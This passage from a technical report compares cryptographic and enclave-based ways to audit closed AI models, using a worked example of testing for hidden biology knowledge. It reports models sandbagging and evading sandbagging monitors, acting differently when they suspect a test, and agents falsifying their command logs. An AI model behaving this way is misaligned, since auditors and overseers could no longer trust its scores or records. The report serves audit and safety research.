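w·x = c + d·b + e·a + d·e

Each side uses its shares to compute its part of the first three terms, and the developer adds the last term, which both sides know. Neither side learns anything about the secrets from the exchanged numbers, 69 and 7, because a and b are random. The two sides can use each set of prepared numbers only once, because if the same a masked two secrets, anyone could subtract one masked value from the other and learn the difference between the secrets (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026, *FuseFSS*).

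In this example, an auditor who saw 84 could divide it by 12 to find the weight. In a real model, the two sides would keep 75 and 9 as shares, use them in the next step, and combine shares only at the end.

The prepared numbers can come from a third party, the *dealer*, or from a slower protocol between the two sides. In an audit, a regulator could act as dealer. It would handle only random numbers, but if it passed a and b to one side, that side could work out the other's secrets.

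### Why nonlinear functions dominate the cost

The developer and the auditor can add shared numbers without exchanging messages. To add the weight and the input above, the developer adds 45 and 31 to get 76, and the auditor adds 62 and 81 to get 143, which wraps to 43. Their results add up to 119, which wraps to 19. Multiplications need the exchange in steps 1 and 2, but all the multiplications in a matrix product can share one round of messages.

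Rounding is much harder. The parties hold 12 as 31 and 81. Dropping the last digit of 12 gives 1, but if each party drops the last digit of its own share, they hold 3 and 8, which add up to 11. The error arises because the original shares add up to 112, which wraps around to 12, and neither party can see that from its own share. Detecting the wraparound requires a comparison on hidden numbers, which takes several more steps. Whole-number versions of language models require this after each multiplication, because that is when they round. Softmax and the other nonlinear functions also require comparisons.

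On an ordinary GPU, matrix multiplication takes most of the time. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) review 62 systems in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* and explain that with cryptography, the nonlinear steps take most of the time instead. Many designers therefore replace those steps with simpler approximations, which changes the model under test.

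Another remedy is *function secret sharing*. The dealer prepares a pair of keys for each comparison, and each side uses its key on a masked number to get its share of the answer without further messages. This moves much of the work into the preparation. Das and colleagues report that SIGMA, a 2024 system of this kind, needs 255 to 419 gigabytes of keys per query for models with 7 to 13 billion weights.

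### Calculating on encrypted numbers

In a toy version of homomorphic encryption, far too weak for real use, the secret key is 997. To encrypt a digit, the auditor adds a small multiple of 10, which is the noise, and a large multiple of 997. The digit 2 could become 2 + 10 + 3 × 997 = 3,003, and the digit 3 could become 3 + 20 + 5 × 997 = 5,008. To decrypt, the auditor divides by 997, takes the remainder and reads its last digit.

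The developer, who doesn't know the key, can add the two encrypted numbers and get 8,011. The auditor divides this by the key, gets a remainder of 35, and reads the last digit, 5, which is 2 + 3. The developer can also multiply the encrypted numbers and get 15,039,024. Dividing that by the key leaves a remainder of 276, so the auditor reads 6, which is 2 × 3.

The noise has grown, however. The original remainders were 12 and 23, and the product's remainder is 276. Multiplying by 3,003 again would raise it to 276 × 12 = 3,312, which is larger than the key. The auditor would then get a remainder of 321 and read its last digit, 1, instead of the correct 2 (from 2 × 3 × 2 = 12).

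Real schemes also allow only a limited number of multiplications in a row before the server has to refresh the encrypted number, a step known as *bootstrapping*. Roughly, the server carries out the decryption in encrypted form, using an encrypted copy of the key, so it never sees the number itself. This is slow. In *Cachemir*, Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026) found that refreshing took 1.78 of the 3.02 seconds that one layer of Llama-3-8B needed per token on a GPU.

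The server can only add and multiply, so it has to replace softmax and similar functions with polynomials, which are accurate only within a chosen range. For example, 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 is close to eˣ at x = 1 (2.67 against 2.72) but not at x = 5 (39 against 148). A wider range needs a longer polynomial, which takes more multiplications and more refreshing.

With good polynomials, the model loses little accuracy on ordinary text. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the approximated Llama-3-8B predicted Wikipedia text as well as the original. But developers set the polynomials' ranges by running sample text through the model. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn that this does not guarantee that every input will stay in range, so they add safety margins and checks. Auditors often use strange prompts on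 purpose, and a prompt that pushed activations out of range could make the encrypted model behave differently from the one customers use.

### Encrypting the questions or encrypting the weights

Homomorphic encryption can protect either side's secret in an audit, depending on who encrypts. Multiparty computation can protect both at once.

| Arrangement | Who runs the model | Hidden from the developer | Hidden from the auditor |
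|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor encrypts the questions | Developer | Questions and answers | Weights, which stay on the developer's servers |
| Developer encrypts the weights | Auditor | Questions | Weights, and the answers until the developer decrypts them |
| Both split their secrets into shares | Both together | Questions | Weights |

Usually the auditor encrypts its questions, the developer computes on them with its ordinary weights, and only the auditor can read the result. The developer therefore can't check what it receives. In Fan and colleagues' system, the user's computer converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and encrypts that. A dishonest auditor could encrypt made-up lists instead, and freely chosen inputs make it easier to work out weights from the results. The auditor would also need the full embedding table, which for Llama-3-8B has about 128,000 rows of 4,096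 numbers, more than 6% of the model's weights. Fan and colleagues treat the weights as public, so neither problem affects their system, but the developer of a closed model would have to solve both.

Encrypting the weights lets the auditor run the test on its own computers, where the developer can't see the questions. But the result comes out encrypted with the developer's key, so the developer has to decrypt it. The developer could report a false score, and a dishonest auditor could submit an encrypted weight for decryption and call it a score. The calculation also gets slower, because every multiplication by a weight involves two encrypted numbers. The three homomorphic systems timed below, including Yu's and Fan's, leave the weights unencrypted on the server.

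Multiparty computation has weaknesses of its own. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues reviewed, 49 protect both the input and the model, but protecting the model usually means hiding only the weights, while the architecture and prompt length stay visible. Also, 55 of the systems assume that both sides follow the protocol, though they may try to learn from what they see. If the developer in the example reported its share as 76 instead of 75, the auditor would get 85 and have no way to notice the error. Protocols that catch such cheating exist, but they need considerably more computing resources. Even these do not verify that the developer entered the weights of the model it sells, which would take a separate proof or attestation.

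### TRUCE

*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) compares five ways of testing a model on secret questions. Three require trusting one party, either the developer, the owner of the questions (if the model is open) or a third party that receives both the model and the questions. The other two use an enclave and multiparty computation. The researchers, at Microsoft Research India, used SIGMA for the multiparty computation and ran public models on H100 GPUs, with a fast network between the two sides.

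| Model | Third party, per question | Enclave | Multiparty computation | Data exchanged per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, a small older model | 0.0014 s | 0.0016 s | 1.3 s | 0.8 GB |
| Airavata, a Hindi model | 0.0083 s | 0.0085 s | 12.2 s | 15 GB |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0530 s | 0.0535 s | 12.3 s | 39 GB |

The enclave added 1–2% overhead for the two larger models, less than most later tests have found. Multiparty computation took about 230 times as long as ordinary computation for Llama-2-7B. A test of 5,153 questions would have taken about 18 hours instead of less than five minutes, and the two sides would have exchanged 199 terabytes. Rajore and colleagues call this overhead tractable. That is fair for the 400 biology questions, which would take about 82 minutes and 15 terabytes, if the answers are single tokens and both computers are in the same data centre.

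The total was probably higher. Das and colleagues classify SIGMA's published timings as covering only the online phase, which excludes key preparation, and the TRUCE timings probably exclude it too. At 255 gigabytes of keys per query, 400 questions would use 102 terabytes.

Rajore and colleagues also considered how outsiders could check a secret test for bad questions. The owner first publishes a commitment to every question, then opens 100 that the checker picks at random. If fewer than 95% of the test's questions are good, the chance that all 100 turn out to be good is at most about 0.6%. The 100 opened questions are no longer secret.

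Beers and Toner report that OpenMined lists multiparty computation among its tools. However, no developer seems to have publicly let an auditor test a closed model using either multiparty computation or homomorphic encryption.

### Costs in 2025 and 2026

The table gives the best-documented results for models large enough to write useful text. The first three systems use multiparty computation, and their figures come from Das and colleagues. The others use homomorphic encryption, and the user sends only an encrypted prompt and receives an encrypted result. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the fastest of the homomorphic systems.

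| System | Model | Time | Data exchanged | Hardware | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA (2024) | 7–13 billion weights | 23–38 s per run | 12–19 GB, plus 255–419 GB of keys | GPUs | An honest dealer |
| PUMA (2023) | 7 billion | 164 s per token | 2.1 GB | Three parties on a fast network | No two parties collude |
| BumbleBee (2025) | 7 billion | 832 s per token | 5.6 GB | CPUs | Both sides follow the protocol |
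| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 97 s per token | Prompt and result | One A100 | The server follows the protocol |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 366 s to read 128 tokens | Prompt and result | One H100 | The server follows the protocol |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 21.6 s to read 128 tokens | Prompt and result | Eight RTX PRO 6000s | The server follows the protocol |

These figures are hard to compare. Das and colleagues checked all 1,891 possible pairs of systems in their review and found only one pair that reported results on the same terms. For example, *From Models to Services*, a 2026 review of ways to check AI services, gives PUMA's speed as about five minutes per token, while the 164 seconds above apply to the second token, after the system has read the prompt. Yu and colleagues measured the parts of the model separately and added up the times.

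The homomorphic results are less discouraging for short questions with one-letter answers. At 21.6 seconds each, 400 questions of up to 128 tokens would take 2.4 hours on eight GPUs. At 97 seconds per token, however, one 500-token answer would take more than 13 hours. Unlike ordinary users, auditors can send many questions together, which reduces the time per query. NEXUS, a homomorphic system, needs about 52 seconds per token for each query in a batch of 32, but about 28 minutes for a single query.

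Model size is the larger obstacle. From 2024 to July 2026, when Das and colleagues stopped collecting results, the largest model anyone had run under full cryptographic protection had 13 billion weights. They estimate that SIGMA's method would need about 115 seconds, 58 gigabytes of messages and 1.4 terabytes of keys for each run of a 70-billion-weight model. Sending the keys for one run would take about 20 minutes over a 9.4-gigabit-per-second network, so sending the keys for 400 questions would take five and a half days. In *SoK*, Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026) found no full demonstration of homomorphic encryption on a model above 8 billion weights and put the slowdown at roughly 10,000 times. Only a fifth of the implementations they reviewed ran an unmodified standard model with the whole prompt encrypted.

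The leading closed models are far larger, and many large models are now mixtures of experts. The choice of expert depends on the prompt, so the system has to hide it. The simplest way is to run every expert, but that loses the design's computational savings. *SecMoE* (2026) describes a protocol that selects the expert's weights in secret and then computes only once. It sent 1.8 to 29.8 times less data than two earlier systems.

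Several protocols are faster than SIGMA but protect less information. Ma and colleagues made SIGMA's approach 1.24 to 1.5 times as fast, but they treat the model as public by default. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) reports a protocol 11 to 14 times as fast as SIGMA that also works for Llama-2-70B and detects cheating servers. It hides the user's prompts from two servers that do not collude, but the weights are public, so it would not help an auditor of a closed model.

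### Activations stay hidden too

Both methods hide activations as thoroughly as they hide weights. The protocols aim to reveal nothing beyond the final output (Cheng 2025). In the multiplication example, the auditor's share of 9 reveals nothing about the product, and an auditor who saved such shares from every layer of a model would have only random numbers.

The auditor can learn from the internals only if both sides agree to decrypt something. If the activations are split into secret shares, the developer has to send its half. If the auditor encrypted the questions, the activations are encrypted with the auditor's key, so the developer only has to return them. This is technically easy, but it brings back the egress problem, because enough activations reveal the weights however they reach the auditor. The developer should limit how many numbers it returns rather than the size of the files,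 since encryption makes files much larger than their contents. In Yu and colleagues' system, one encrypted block can hold 32,768 numbers, or eight full activation vectors from Llama-3-8B.

It is better to analyse the activations while they are still hidden. A linear probe is a weighted sum, which takes little computation under both methods, and steering takes even less because it only adds a vector. The auditor can also keep the probe secret. But a secret probe with 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else returns one activation exactly, so the developer would want to release only a yes-or-no answer for each statement, or one accuracy figure for all of them. Either requires a comparison, which takes much more computation than a weighted sum, but only one comparison is needed for each statement.

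Training the probe under encryption would take more computation, because every training step uses the exponential function. Using gradients to search for prompts would require backpropagating through the whole model, which none of the systems above does. An auditor who is exploring would also need the developer's agreement and another slow run each time they wanted to examine something new inside the model. *From Models to Services* notes that all these methods require the provider to run the protocol, so the developer has to take part throughout.

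Some of the newest systems avoid most of the overhead by decrypting inside a small trusted machine. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) compares its design with MOSAIC, which hides both the prompts and the weights of a 72-billion-weight model from the GPUs that do most of the arithmetic. Those GPUs multiply masked numbers, while one trusted GPU, which could sit in an enclave, removes the masks and computes the nonlinear functions on the unmasked values. MOSAIC takes about half a second per token, far faster than anything in the table above. It adds some noise to the results and does not check the other GPUs' work.

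In this design, the activations exist in readable form on the trusted GPU, so an auditor's probe could run there with almost no extra computation. But the auditor and the developer would again have to trust the hardware and would still have to agree on what may leave it.

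## Which audit methods each kind of infrastructure supports

An auditor can get a score from any of the arrangements above, but very few of them let an auditor trace a behaviour through a model's layers. Eight methods cover most of what auditors do. One of these, the *log-likelihood check*, reads the probability that a model gives to a particular answer without the model having to write it. Another, *circuit analysis*, traces a behaviour to the parts of the model that produce it, usually by patching one part after another and recording how the output changes.

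### The least each method needs

The sizes below assume two bytes per number and a model with the dimensions of Llama 3.3 70B.

| Method | Internals | Read or write | Rounds with the auditor | Smallest useful output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret-prompt test | None | Neither | One | One score, about 9 bits for 400 questions |
| Log-likelihood check | Logits for a few chosen tokens | Read | One | 3.2 KB for four answer options on 400 questions |
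| Probe | Activations from one layer | Read | A few, to find the right layer | 0.4 KB for scores on 200 statements |
| Activation steering | Activations from one layer | Write, plus some reading to find the vector | A few, to set the strength | The model's answers, or a score |
| Gradient-based attack search | Gradients with respect to the input | Read | One, if the search runs on the server | One prompt, about 43 bytes for 20 tokens |
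| Circuit analysis | Activations of single attention heads and other small parts | Read and write | Dozens | 10 KB for one number per attention head |
| Fine-tuning for hidden abilities | The weights, or an adapter beside them | Write | A few | Two scores, before and after |
| Inspection or comparison of weights | The weights | Read | One to compare, many to inspect | A 32-byte hash to compare |

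Except for weight inspection, these outputs are tiny, so a developer that runs the analysis on its own servers could set a very low egress limit and still allow nearly everything in the table.

The number of rounds is harder to reduce. Llama 3.3 70B has 5,120 attention heads (64 in each of 80 layers). Patching each one in turn would take about 3.4 hours at the speed NDIF's developers measured, and could run unattended. But the auditor then tests the heads that mattered in combination or on new prompts, and can't write those programs before seeing the first results.

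An agreement should name the internals the auditor can access and say whether the auditor can change them, because an access level alone doesn't specify this. The AL3 level that Charnock and colleagues propose includes activations, gradients and logits, but their list does not mention reading the weights. Hurel and colleagues use the same labels but include the weights in AL3. An auditor promised "AL3 access" could expect to read the weights under the second definition, but not necessarily under the first.

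### The methods and the infrastructures compared

In the next table, "closed" means outsiders have publicly carried out the method, or its main step, on a closed commercial model. "Open" means someone has done so on an open-weight language model. "Possible" means there is no public example but no known obstacle in principle, and "no" means the design or the cost rules the method out.

| Method | Embedded staff | Remote interpretability | Fine-tuning services | Enclaves | Zero-knowledge proofs | Encrypted computation |
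|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret-prompt tests | No | No | No | Closed | No | Open |
| Log-likelihood checks | Possible | Open | Open | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Probes | Possible | Open | No | Open | Possible | Possible |
| Activation steering | Possible | Open | No | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Gradient-based attack search | Possible | Possible | No | Possible | Possible | No |
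| Circuit analysis | Possible | Open | No | Possible | No | No |
| Fine-tuning for hidden abilities | Possible | Possible | Closed | Open | Possible | No |
| Inspection or comparison of weights | Possible | Open | No | Possible | Open | No |

Only two of the 48 cells reach "closed", and neither involved a developer's strongest model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also notes a gap between the secure audit infrastructure that is possible and what developers have put in place.

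The embedded column looks weaker than it is, because developers' own researchers already use several of these methods on closed models and an embedded auditor could too. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes how Anthropic used probes on its Claude Mythos Preview model to measure how often it suspected it was being tested. The model wrote that it suspected a test at a rate of 0.8%, while the probes and related tools found unwritten suspicion at a rate of 6.5%. When Anthropic steered that model and Claude Opus 4.6 away from suspecting a test, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. No outside auditor has publicly reported either kind of experiment.

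Outsiders have come closest to steering a closed model by editing its written reasoning. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo Research removed the passages in which o3 considered whether it was being tested, and the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. The method changes only text, but ordinary interfaces don't let customers edit a model's reasoning.

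Other cells need some explanation:

- Embedded auditors can't run secret tests because the developer owns the computers they work on. Zero-knowledge proofs fail for a different reason, since the developer has to run the model on the questions.
- Remote interpretability services let users read weights only because the models are open. For a closed model, that cell would become "no".
- Fine-tuning services earn their "closed" from businesses that train models for their own purposes. An auditor who used one to look for weapons knowledge would probably run into the developer's safety check.
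- A log-likelihood check in an enclave is easier than reading activations there, which the GLM-5.1 test has already shown. It is only "possible" because nobody seems to have reported one.
- Zero-knowledge proofs score well on weights because FlashProve ties each reply to a committed file. This compares weights without letting the auditor see any of them.
- A proof could confirm a finished circuit analysis, for example that switching off three heads removes a behaviour, but it gives the auditor no help in finding the three heads.
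- Cost accounts for most of the "no" entries under encrypted computation, since cryptography doesn't forbid backpropagation.

### Auditing the claim that a model hides no dangerous biology

Suppose a developer makes this claim about a new model, and the model answers 90 of an auditor's 400 secret questions correctly. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 100. The model may still know the answers and choose wrong ones. The developer may have tried to train the knowledge away but left enough that a little more training would restore it. The model may answer honestly only when it doesn't suspect a test. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* lists suppressed capabilities and badly removed hazardous knowledge among the things black-box tests can't reliably detect.

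The score of 90 is weak evidence of sandbagging by itself. Guessing gives a standard deviation of about 8.7, so a model that only guessed could easily score 90. A score of 60 would be suspicious, because a model has to be able to identify many of the right answers to avoid them that consistently. A competent sandbagger would aim for about 100. Reading the model's reasoning may not expose sandbagging either. Charnock and colleagues' paper on embedded assessments cites an OpenAI finding that its Astra model could underperform on request in ways that evaded even monitors built to detect sandbagging. This test can be run in an enclave for a large closed model, or with encrypted computation for a small one.

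Log-likelihoods also show the model's second choice on each of the 310 questions it got wrong. If the model knows nothing, its second choice should be correct on about a third of them, or 103, give or take 8. If the second choice were correct 180 times, the model would almost certainly know more than its answers showed. The developer has to release only four numbers per question, or none if the enclave's program does the counting. A model that also scrambled its second choices would pass this check.

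A probe can look for the same knowledge earlier in the calculation. The auditor trains it to tell correct answers from incorrect ones on harmless biology questions, where nothing would lead the model to withhold answers, then applies it to the 400 secret questions. If the probe picks the right option 310 times, the answers are present in the activations. If it picks the right option only 100 times, the probe may not work on dangerous topics, so the result is weak evidence for the developer's case that the model lacks the knowledge. Because the questions are secret, an enclave is the natural place to run the test, although the auditor could train the probe on any infrastructure that returns activations.

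Fine-tuning tests the claim most directly. The auditor trains the model on 20 correct answers to other biology questions and repeats the test, using a password-locked copy as a control. Only the repeat test needs secrecy, so a fine-tuning service or embedded staff could do the training if the developer lifted its safety check.

Steering and gradient search are useful mainly for refuting the developer's claim. If the score rises when the auditor suppresses the model's suspicion of a test, or if a search finds a prompt that gets good answers, the claim is false. If neither happens, that is only weak evidence for the claim. Circuit analysis could show how a model suppresses an ability, but the auditor doesn't need to know that to reject the claim. Comparing weights would show whether the audited model is the one on sale. With current techniques, reading the weights directly would reveal nothing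 about the model's ability in biology.

Auditors can also use evidence from outside the model. Charnock and colleagues' list of useful disclosures includes estimates of how much dual-use data (data with both harmless and harmful uses) got past the developer's filters. If almost none did, the model has much less harmful knowledge for an audit to miss. An embedded auditor could query the training data to check the estimate, while a remote auditor would have to accept the developer's figure.

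### What a restricted audit could conclude

With only black-box tests, the auditor could report that the model did no better than guessing on these questions, with these prompts and this amount of effort. More testing narrows this a little. If 3,000 prompts drawn from some large collection all fail to produce a dangerous answer, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of the prompts in that collection would succeed:

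3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.001

That covers the collection and nothing else, so black-box tests can refute the developer's claim but can't establish it.

If auditors can run only pre-approved code, what they can conclude depends on the code both sides approved. Tinfoil (2026) calls this arrangement a "verifiable clean room", in which both sides agree on a program and the auditor receives only its results. If the program only counts correct answers, the auditor learns no more about hidden knowledge than from black-box tests, but has better evidence of which program produced the score. If the program also fine-tunes the model and the control, the auditor could conclude that the same training restored a hidden ability in the control but none in the real model. That conclusion is much stronger, and the auditor can reach it without exploring the model.

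Intermediate results are hard to interpret. Suppose fine-tuning raises the score from 90 to 150. The model may have recovered part of what it knew, or it may have learned something useful from the 20 examples. The adapter may also have been too small to bring back the rest. Separating these explanations takes another experiment, which the two sides haven't approved. They can reduce the problem by approving a program with branches. For example, if the score ends up between 120 and 250, the program could repeat the training with a larger adapter and give a weaker model the same 20 examples. This only works for results the auditor can foresee.

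An embedded auditor has more freedom than a fixed program because the auditor can ask for better data. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they asked how OpenAI had put its data together and then requested a fuller set of transcripts.

Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels, according to how much the auditor must trust the company. Only the highest level would let auditors rule out material deception, and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged the top two levels not yet feasible. The biology claim, stated without qualification, would probably need an audit at one of those two levels. A developer that had knowingly trained a model to hide its abilities would also have a reason to submit a copy without that training for the audit.

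### Whom each arrangement relies on

Every arrangement needs someone or something to be reliable, and it may be different for each thing the two sides want.

| Infrastructure | To keep the weights secret | To keep the questions secret | To get a true result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded staff | The auditors and the people supervising them | The developer | The developer's systems and records, and for the public, the auditors |
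| Remote interpretability | The developer's own restrictions | The developer | The developer |
| Fine-tuning services | The developer's own restrictions | The developer | The developer |
| Enclaves | The chip maker, whoever can touch the machine, and the output limits | The chip maker, whoever can touch the machine, and the rules for hidden code | The chip maker and whoever can touch the machine |
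| Zero-knowledge proofs | Mathematics and the proof software | The developer | Mathematics and the proof software |
| Encrypted computation | Mathematics, and the dealer if there is one | Mathematics, and the dealer if there is one | In most systems, both sides following the protocol |

The two cryptographic methods nearly complement each other, because proofs protect the result and most encrypted systems protect only the secrets. Both depend on the programs that implement the mathematics, which may contain errors.

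The records available to on-site auditors can be unreliable. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood Research estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. The agents had also learned to falsify the record of their commands, and such techniques affected roughly 7% of the transcripts reviewed. An embedded auditor who studies a model's behaviour may therefore depend on the model, as well as the developer, for accurate records.

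The public often has to rely on the auditor without seeing the evidence. Under terms quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo Research can publish what OpenAI's employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or the auditors can establish it independently. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But it will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body outside the company's management will be able to compare them with the public version.

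### Combining the infrastructures

The most useful combination is probably exploration by embedded staff followed by an attested rerun in an enclave. The biology audit could go like this:

1. Before the auditors arrive, the developer publishes a hash of the weights. It then can't retrain the model to pass a test that it has watched the auditors design.
2. The auditors work on site for several weeks with ordinary questions that they don't mind exposing. They try different layers, probes and adapters, and check which of them bring back a known ability in the control copy.
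3. They turn what worked into one program, with fixed settings and a rule for what counts as a failure. Both sides review the program.
4. An enclave loads the weights, checks them against the published hash, and receives the 400 secret questions. The developer has never seen them.
5. The enclave runs the program once and signs the result before releasing it. The auditor and the developer each check the attestation, and so could a regulator.

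*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* proposes a similar design for a different purpose. The system signs outputs inside the enclave and keeps a tamper-evident log outside it. An audit could use such a log to record the hash of the questions, the program and the result.

On-site auditors and a secure enclave make up for each other's weaknesses. The auditors can explore freely and guard the server against physical attacks that enclaves don't withstand. The enclave keeps the questions secret and leaves evidence that others can check. Secret questions also help catch false positives, because an auditor who tries fifty analyses will probably find one that seems to work by chance, but it is unlikely to work again on 400 new questions.

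The rerun covers only what the auditors thought to include, and the developer will know from the exploration roughly what they are looking for. Because the weights are already fixed, the developer can make little use of that knowledge during the current audit. It could use it to prepare its next model, though, so the auditors would have to vary their methods from year to year.

A cheaper version could replace the on-site work with a fine-tuning service. The auditor trains an adapter on harmless questions through the service, and the enclave then loads the base model with the adapter and runs the secret test. An adapter of the size described earlier is only 84 megabytes, so it is easy to move. The auditor would lose access to activations but keep the method most directly relevant to the biology claim. The developer would have to use the same base model in its fine-tuning service and its enclave,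 which the auditor could confirm by comparing hashes.

Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs could also work together. If the proof software ran inside the enclave, the developer would not see the questions, and the auditor would receive a proof of the score as well as an attestation. An attacker who broke the enclave could steal the secrets inside but couldn't make a false score pass the check. For 400 questions with one-letter answers, the proof would add about an hour on one H100 at FlashProve's speed, plus any time added by the enclave. Nobody seems to have tried this with a language model.
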